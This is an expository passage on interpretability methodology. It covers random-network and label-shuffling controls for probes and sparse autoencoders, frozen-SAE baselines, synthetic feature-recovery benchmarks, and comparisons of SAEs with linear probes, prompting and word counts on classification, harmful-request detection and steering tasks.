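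The random labels should be designed to test for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position to test whether the probe can tell successes from failures there. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

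For a number such as a latitude, subtracting accuracies makes no sense. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times, averages the resulting errors, and reports

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}$$

If a probe misplaces cities by 600 km on average, and probes trained on shuffled locations misplace them by 2,400 km, the reduction in error is 0.75. A reduction of zero means the real locations were no easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

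### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

SAEs have no labels to shuffle, so the obvious control is a random model. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on five Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

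- the checkpoint saved before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights randomised;
- the trained model with its weights randomised except for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.

They also included a negative control in which a token had no consistent embedding. They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, had a language model label the latents, and scored samples of 100 latents with the detection and fuzzing tests.

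Detection scores for the trained and random models were similar at all five sizes, and fuzzing scores were similar at the four smallest. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. The negative control scored poorly, so the tests could detect a bad label.

Too little training data does not explain the similarity, because SAEs trained on a billion tokens for two of the models behaved much the same. Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately crude SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, with few latents and only four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse than the normal SAEs but got similar automated interpretation scores, which casts further doubt on the scores.

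In the random versions of the largest model, one latent was most active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share the token "Stark". The language model wrongly labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority. Another latent responded to "small", and its label mentioned adjectives of size. These examples suggest that the SAE found latents for single tokens. It can do this even if the network has learned nothing about them, because a random network still gives the same token the same embedding every time. Such latents are also easy to describe, and their activations are easy to predict.

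Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's strongest examples were spread over different tokens. In the random models, latents that responded to a wider range of tokens tended to have less accurate labels. In the trained model, some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. A true latent for legal language would be one of these, since it should respond to "lessee", "indemnify" and "hereinafter". The researchers call this analysis preliminary, but it found a difference between the trained and random models that the average scores didn't show.

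They also considered why random layers leave anything for an SAE to find. SAEs rely on superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at once. Suppose the activation is

$$x=Dz+\varepsilon$$

where $z$ holds the few active features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

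$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An SAE may therefore recover structure that was already in the text or the embeddings.

Real layers aren't linear, so Heap and colleagues also put artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions through a small random network. An SAE needed far fewer active latents to describe the original data than to describe random noise with the same mean and spread. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through the network, because the noise had also become easy to describe sparsely. Random layers may therefore make data look sparsely structured, as well as preserve sparse structure already in the data. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

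Other researchers have found differences between trained and random networks, Bricken and colleagues (2023) in a one-layer language model and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in models trained on board games. These results fit the narrow claim in Heap and colleagues' January 2026 revision that a high average score does not show that an SAE has learned anything extra from a trained model. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra. They recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract a latent is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE's dictionary instead of the model.

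### A test with twenty random networks

Some comparisons are too close to judge by eye. If a legal probe scores 95% on a trained model and 93% on one random network, another random network might well score 96%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a Monte Carlo test, which estimates how often random networks do at least as well as the real one. The researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ random networks and calculates

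$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks scoring at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

With $B=20$ and no random network reaching 95%, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the twenty reaches 95%, $p$ rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above it. The one added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real network as one more draw. If the real network were no different from the others, it would have at most a one in 21 chance of being the sole top scorer. Without the added ones, $p$ would be zero whenever no random network matched the real one's score, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from twenty runs.

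The test is valid for any number of random networks, but a small number limits how strong the evidence can be. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.5 with one random network and about 0.0099 with a hundred. Twenty are enough for one planned comparison at a threshold of 0.05. A researcher who tests twelve layers and divides the threshold by twelve to correct for multiple comparisons would need at least 239.

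Three experiments in the paper apply the test to probes, with 100 random networks each. In the first, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the sentiment. The probes on all layers of the pretrained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions. The gap widened in later layers, where a larger test might detect a difference, so the result doesn't prove that training added nothing.

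Probes on 500 sentences predicted parts of speech. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above randomly initialized networks. Their advantage over these networks was also much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

The third experiment examined a more ambitious claim, that language models build a map of the world. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location ($R^2$ of about 0.45). When the researchers kept these embeddings but randomised the later layers, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model did slightly better than this baseline, and by its final layers the difference was clear, at about 25 standard deviations.

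That figure alone could mislead, because random networks that share the same embeddings may give results so close to one another that a small improvement can amount to many standard deviations. A paper should also give the two $R^2$ values. In this case, the later layers add information about location, but much of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings.

### Choosing a null control

The place experiment randomised Pythia's later layers but kept its trained embeddings, so it tested what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training as a whole made a difference.

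| Null control | What it preserves | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | The architecture and the input text | Does the finding depend on training? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | What the model learned about individual tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Randomise one block of layers | What the model learned elsewhere | Does the finding depend on this block? |
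| Rotate the activations at random | The distances and angles between them | Does the finding depend on particular neurons? |
| Shuffle the labels | The activations and the proportion of each label | Would the analysis also fit meaningless labels? |
| Give each word a random label | A fixed link between words and labels | Could the probe succeed by memorising words? |
| Use an early checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Did the finding emerge later in training? |

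A control that works for one method may be useless for another. Rotating the activations doesn't change a standard linear probe's score, because training can find the matching rotated direction. Rotation is a better test of claims about single neurons, because it can show whether neurons differ from arbitrary directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with random directions for the same reason.

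Most of these controls take little compute for probes because they don't require retraining the language model. Some need at most one more pass of the data through it. SAEs take more compute because each random model needs its own SAE, and a small group may not have the compute to train twenty. A study with one or two random models can still expose a problem, as Heap and colleagues' did, but it can't support a small p-value.

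A network with random weights can also compute something of interest. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas train only a model's embedding layers and leave the rest random. Anything such a model learns to do must already be possible with its random layers, given a suitable way of encoding the inputs and outputs. A researcher who finds a working mechanism in such a model has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. Early checkpoints are a useful addition to fully random networks when testing claims about how a mechanism arose.

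### When the trained and random networks tie

The main objection to random-network controls is that a random network still passes on structure in its input, such as which words a contract contains. A probe might therefore identify contracts equally well from a random network and from a trained model that has an excellent representation of legal language, so equal accuracy does not show that the trained model lacks the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point for parts of speech and argues that the quantity of interest is how much the trained model improves on the random baseline.

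Hewitt and Liang had already found a case where this improvement is misleadingly small. They passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained network and compared the result with ELMo's two trained layers. The table gives the percentages for a linear probe.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
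| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on real tags, but this gap may understate what training added, because the probe is much worse at memorising words from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relies less on word identity there and more on grammatical information that ELMo has derived from context. They also cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found a similarly small gap, but with less training data, probes on the trained model did significantly better than those on the untrained one.

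The improvement over a random network can therefore understate what training did. A trained layer may replace one source of information with a better one, leaving the probe's accuracy almost unchanged. A random network that already scores 96.3% also leaves little room for improvement. Selectivity is more informative in this case, but it needs a baseline too. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. The untrained network has a selectivity of 20.6, so a fairly high value does not show that a network's layers learned the property.

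Harder test examples would help to resolve such ties. For the legal probe, a researcher could collect novels and news reports that use the same words as contracts, so that vocabulary alone would not give the answer. The two-object pictures did something similar for saliency maps. If the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the untrained one with these texts, that would be good evidence that training produced more than a record of the words.

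## Do learned features score better than random ones?

Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and randomise part of the SAE. If training finds directions that the model uses, a trained SAE should score well above one with random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on two language models. They also tested whether SAEs recover the features of artificial data, where the true features are known.

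The first version, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract on the ICML website concludes more narrowly that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It also limits the poor result on artificial data to three of the four SAE designs, while the first abstract applied it to SAEs in general. The headline scores on language models are the same in both. Later additions include significance tests, runs on a second artificial dataset and a protocol for other researchers.

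### Recovering 3,200 known features

Each artificial activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 features from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

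The four designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the 20 most active latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch, so the average is 20 per activation. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The Matryoshka SAE in this test uses the BatchTopK rule, but the first part of its dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself.

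| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When feature frequencies varied, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the features, almost all of them common ones. The most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. With this spread, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE that found only those would already explain much of the variance.

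The test in which all features occur equally often is stronger evidence. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, or about a thousandth of all feature occurrences, but still explained 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of its input while learning almost none of the right directions.

But TopK recovered nearly every feature from the same data, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other designs must have failed because of how they limit activity or how they were trained. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK needs explaining because the two are so similar, but Korznikov and colleagues only guess that TopK's simpler rule is more stable. They doubt that TopK would do as well on language models, because partly random TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones there.

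### Three partly frozen autoencoders

The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each active latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting one or the other:

- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that never changes, while the encoder trains as usual.
- The frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train as usual.
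- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and lets them move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

The main experiments used 2,304-dimensional activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The baselines used the same data order and settings as the ordinary SAEs.

Besides reconstruction, the researchers measured automated interpretation scores for 200 random latents, using balanced tests like those described earlier. For sparse probing, they picked the one or five latents whose activity differed most between texts with and without some property, such as a profession or a programming language. They then trained a classifier on those latents alone, where guessing would score 0.5.

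The causal editing test measures how well researchers can change one fact without changing others. For example, they copy the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Korznikov and colleagues plot interpretation scores for the fully frozen baselines as distributions, so those cells have no mean.

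| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretation score | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

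### Where the headline numbers come from

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, but the 0.73 for editing comes from a different baseline, the soft-frozen decoder. The 0.87 for interpretation also appears to come from the soft-frozen decoder, although the main text gives 0.88.

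No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three tests. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but scores only 0.659 on probing with one latent, and the frozen decoder scores 0.554 on editing. Taking the best of the three baselines on each test therefore makes them look stronger as a group than any one of them is. For the headline result, the researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions to match those in which real activations vary most, so the directions were not wholly arbitrary. With uniformly random directions, the probing score was 0.669.

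A decoder frozen at uniformly random directions nearly matched the trained SAE in one case, JumpReLU probing with one latent, where it scored 0.702 against 0.704. The frozen JumpReLU decoder still scored lower on probing with five latents (0.771 against 0.843) and on editing (0.591 against 0.722).

Editing scores should be compared with about 0.5, the score expected from an edit that changes nothing, since such an edit leaves all the other facts alone. In Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder failed, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527. Because a working SAE and a broken one score barely differently on that layer, a tie there between trained and frozen SAEs is weak evidence that they are equally good. The same applies to layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512.

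The comparison at layer 12 of Gemma is more informative. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.22 above the do-nothing level, and the frozen decoder scored 0.05 above it, about a quarter as much. In single runs with 160 or more active latents, the frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 and the trained SAE 0.72–0.74. Reconstruction shows a similar gap. In single JumpReLU runs, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen decoder 79%, the frozen encoder 60% and the frozen decoder 58%.

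The significance tests in the later version give similar results. For BatchTopK on Llama, both fully frozen baselines were significantly worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing, while the soft-frozen decoder was significantly worse only on reconstruction. The soft-frozen decoder may still differ from the trained SAE on the other tests. Its probing score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.046, so a real difference of several points could easily go undetected in a few runs.

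### How far a direction can move

The claim that random features match learned ones on editing rests on the soft-frozen decoder, and its directions are not random by the end of training. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the latent may move as far as

$$w=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a model's direction for legal language will be almost at right angles to $r$. Training can therefore set $u$ close to the legal direction and give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction. The closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it.

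Korznikov and colleagues defend the limit of 0.8 with a calculation. The chance that an arbitrary feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is less than $10^{-315}$, and they infer that the baseline can't represent features beyond what chance allows. The calculation is right, but it concerns features close to where the latents start. A latent can carry a good deal of information about a feature at a cosine of 0.6. Several latents can also share the work. If four latents each have a component of 0.6 along the legal direction and their random parts are unrelated, the sum of their directions has a cosine of about

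$$\frac{4\times0.6}{\sqrt{(4\times0.6)^2+4\times0.8^2}}\approx0.83$$

with the legal direction. This may help to explain the baseline's high editing score, since an edit can change many latents at once. It fits the probing results less well, because the soft-frozen decoder was still far behind the trained SAE with five latents.

The encoders of the soft-frozen and frozen-decoder SAEs have no such limit, so training can determine which texts activate a latent. Interpretation scores and sparse probing depend only on when latents are active, so neither baseline is a proper null control for those tests. The frozen-encoder SAE is closer to one, and it did worse than the trained SAE on both tests.

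The choice of 0.8 was based partly on how an ordinary JumpReLU SAE trains. After a tenth of its training, the SAE explained 82% of the variance, against 86% at the end, and many of its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting points. A soft-frozen SAE is therefore more like an SAE stopped early than like a random one. Its scores are good evidence for what the researchers call lazy training, in which small adjustments to random directions achieve most of the reconstruction, but poor evidence that an SAE can score well without learning.

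A stricter limit would make a better control, though a minimum cosine of 0.95 still allows a component of 0.31 along a learned direction, and 0.99 allows 0.14. Researchers who use this baseline should report how the scores change with the limit, along with the scores for both fully frozen versions.

### The best of 73,728 latents

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that frozen SAEs do well on sparse probing because, in so large a dictionary, some latents will match any concept by chance. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a researcher has 200 texts, half of them legal, and none of the latents has anything to do with law. In this sample, each latent's correlation with the legal label will differ slightly from zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. The largest of $m$ such correlations on $n$ examples is roughly

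$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 73{,}728}{200}}\approx0.33$$

The formula assumes independent latents and gives a slightly high value (0.31 is closer). If the researcher had chosen a single latent in advance, a correlation of 0.33 would be very strong evidence that it was related, since an unrelated latent would have a correlation that far from zero only about three times in a million. When she picks the best of 73,728 latents, she should expect a correlation of about this size even if all of them are unrelated.

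Any latent picked for its high score should be scored again on new texts. On 200 new texts, an unrelated latent has an expected correlation of zero, and its measured correlation will fall between −0.14 and 0.14 about 95% of the time. A latent with a true correlation of 0.33 would stay near 0.33. Using more texts to choose the latent also helps. With 20,000, the best unrelated latent would reach a correlation of only about 0.03.

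Rarely active latents need special care because they can look perfect by chance. If a latent is active on just five of the 200 texts, the chance that all five are legal is about 3%. Among 1,000 such latents, about 30 would appear to detect legal language without a false alarm.

A random direction may also happen to overlap with the model's direction for legal language. A latent that responds to the random direction will then predict legal text in every new sample, so testing on new texts does not remove this kind of luck. The correlation is real, but training the SAE did not produce it. Sparse probing normally measures accuracy on new texts, so the frozen encoder's score of 0.638 probably reflects such chance overlaps far more than coincidences in the sample.

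A researcher can rule out both kinds by picking the best legal latent from a frozen-encoder SAE in the same way as from the trained one, then comparing the two latents on new texts. If they score about the same, the detector may still be usable, but the SAE's training contributed little to it.

### More realistic artificial data

In the 3,200-feature test, every feature occurred independently of the others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only alongside a general one, just as leases occur only within legal text. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

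SynthSAEBench is more complicated than the earlier dataset, but its feature directions overlap much less. The earlier dataset has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that SAEs which fail on independent features are unlikely to do better on features with realistic dependencies. That argument is weak, because the directions in their data may overlap more than those in a real model, which would make the features harder to recover.

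No design recovered the features fully in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to its closest feature and measured how well the latent's activity tracked that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so they could not give every feature its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. They conclude that the shortfall comes from the SAEs themselves, since every feature in the dataset is a direction by construction.

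SynthSAEBench also gives a clearer example of good reconstruction without good features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They explained the most variance of any design but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance but recovered features better. When the researchers crowded the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

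Korznikov and colleagues then ran their own four designs on SynthSAEBench and reported that the results confirmed their earlier findings. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.825 between each feature and its nearest latent when 100 latents were active, compared with 0.375 for Matryoshka. But ranking their eight runs by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, with only one adjacent pair swapped. On this evidence, explained variance was a good way to compare SAEs, even though a high value did not guarantee good recovery.

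The two papers also report opposite results for Matryoshka, which had the best recovery in one and the worst in the other. They used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so it is too early to rank the designs. Artificial data also has a more basic limit, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related, and some may not be single directions.

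### Do better SAEs get better scores?

A test that gives random SAEs high scores might still rank SAEs in the right order. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined whether the tests in SAEBench rank SAEs correctly. SAEBench is the standard collection of SAE tests and includes those that Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin describes his audit as complementary to their result.

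Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their sparse probing scores with how closely their directions matched the true features. For single features common enough for the SAEs to learn, the rank correlation was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. For features too rare to learn, it was 0.01 and 0.23, so the scores mostly reflected what the SAEs had learned. Sparse probing scores therefore seem informative about SAE quality, which the frozen baselines alone would not show. He could not check interpretation scores or causal editing this way because both need a real language model or real text.

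Two other SAEBench tests did badly. The first measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier. It gave a perfect SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The second measures how selectively an SAE can damage a classifier for one category. When it removed 500 latents at a time, its scores fell as the SAEs trained. A good test needs to give low scores to frozen baselines, which should do badly, and high scores to an SAE built from known features, which should do well.

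Chanin also measured how much scores change when researchers rerun a test on the same SAE with a new seed. For a released SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, he calculated the smallest difference between two single scores that is reliable at the 95% level. It was 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.012 for probing with five, 0.016 for interpretation and 0.004 for causal editing. These thresholds don't account for differences between training runs, which can be larger.

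By this standard, the headline probing gap of about 0.03 is too small to interpret from single scores. The frozen decoder might match the trained SAE or score 0.06 lower. With five latents, the trained SAE scores 0.052 higher, more than four times the threshold. A newer version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five and has a threshold of 0.004 with one latent, so it would test the frozen baselines much more precisely.

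Korznikov and colleagues now recommend a protocol for anyone who cites standard scores as evidence that a new SAE design learns meaningful features. Researchers should train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, use several seeds where possible, and judge the gap on each test separately, since it can differ between tests. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so a single set of baselines at that scale would add about a day and a half.

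## Does the method beat a simpler one at the same task?

A trained SAE can beat every frozen baseline and still be a poor tool. A researcher looking for contracts in an archive could instead train a linear probe on labelled passages, count words, or ask a language model whether each passage is legal text. A null control, such as a frozen baseline, doesn't show whether one of these would work better.

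The legal latent could be meaningful even if it lost to a keyword list, because a latent can be part of the model's mechanism without being useful for a task. But nobody has a verified list of the concepts inside a real language model, so several research groups have used practical tasks as an indirect test. If SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, they should make some measurable task easier.

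### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on classification in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline made the front page, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they used sparse probing, fitting a logistic regression to 16 or 128 latents. They compared it with five baselines that used the activations directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each baseline, they chose from ten settings.

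The researchers wanted to know what SAE probes add to a toolkit that already contains the other methods. Let $B$ be the baselines, $S$ the SAE probes, and $m^*$ the method in a set that scores best on validation data. The gain is

$$\text{gain}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B\cup S)\big)-\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big)$$

Choosing on validation data keeps a lucky winner from inflating the test score.

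With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. An extra method can lower the test score because it may score best on the validation data by chance and be chosen over a better method.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, where a ready-made list of concepts might keep a probe from learning chance patterns in the training data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half the labels, and changed the kind of text between training and testing. SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions, and often did worse than logistic regression when the kind of text changed. One latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their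 French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

### A weak baseline and a better one

Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, so that the probe could use information from every token, and did the same with each dimension of the activation for the baseline. This handicaps the baseline, because a latent's peak suggests that its concept appeared somewhere in the text, whereas a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way worked poorly.

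They built a better rival, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its score is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Training sets $q$, which determines the weights, and $v$, the direction the probe looks for.

| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
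| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens, chosen on validation data | Last token or all tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

A researcher who stopped at the second row would report a ninefold increase in wins from pooling, but more than half of those wins disappeared once the baseline could use all the tokens too. The numbers of wins are also small. The percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but they don't fit the 60 datasets that the paper's February 2025 version mentions for this experiment.

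*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the paper's results "substantially more negative" than those in the team's post from a few months earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues report in the paper that some early conclusions in favour of SAEs did not hold up when compared with proper baselines. They also point out that probing is an imperfect test, because even knowing a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe.

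### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had put a lot of work into SAEs, reached a similar result in 2025 and published it as informal notes. They tried to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals). They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. The test set also included harmless requests that quote harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

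A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A set of about 20 latents fit it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, that a few meaningful latents would generalise better than a probe that could use anything in the activations. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

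Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost information. Linear probes trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. With an SAE trained further on chats, the gap was 0.039.

Because the linear probe was nearly perfect, this experiment could show that SAEs were worse but could hardly show that they were better. Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged if SAEs had nearly matched the probe by a different method. They are also unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe here, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. They gave SAE research lower priority, citing other groups' negative results as well as their own, but they don't consider SAEs useless.

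### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. The researchers took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write texts about each one. Supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept. The detection test included texts that use a related word in another sense. If the concept were legal language, such a text might be a grammar lesson about "sentences".

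In the steering test, the steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero, as when a fluent answer lacks the concept or a string of legal terms ignores the instruction. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and five others to score the method.

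| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

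The difference of means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both tasks.

At detection, the SAE scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but far below a classifier that counts words. Choosing the latent with the training data removed most of the gap, so much of the SAE's poor result came from the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the labels tend towards single tokens and miss abstract concepts. If a latent for indemnity clauses is labelled "legal language", AxBench tests it on all kinds of legal text and it fails, while a probe learns from the examples. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the latents themselves, but it is a reason for caution when someone has to find a latent by its published label.

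Language models write about a concept in predictable words, and a method that only counts words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914 on this test. The high scores of the better methods are therefore weak evidence of how well they read the model's representation.

Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The SAE's steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157, and the linear probe was among the best in the table at detection and the worst at steering.

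### Better latents for steering

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) replies that SAEs steer better when researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output. The texts that activate a latent may not predict that effect well, as Paulo and colleagues' latent for words about reputation showed.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) combined this idea with labelled data. It used posts from 11 forums of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For every pair of a latent and a tag, the researchers measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They removed latents with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best pairs. On AxBench's steering test with Gemma 2 9B, the chosen latents did about as well as LoRA on several forums, but not as well as prompting. Skipping the output-effect filter made a modest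 difference, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to labelled text.

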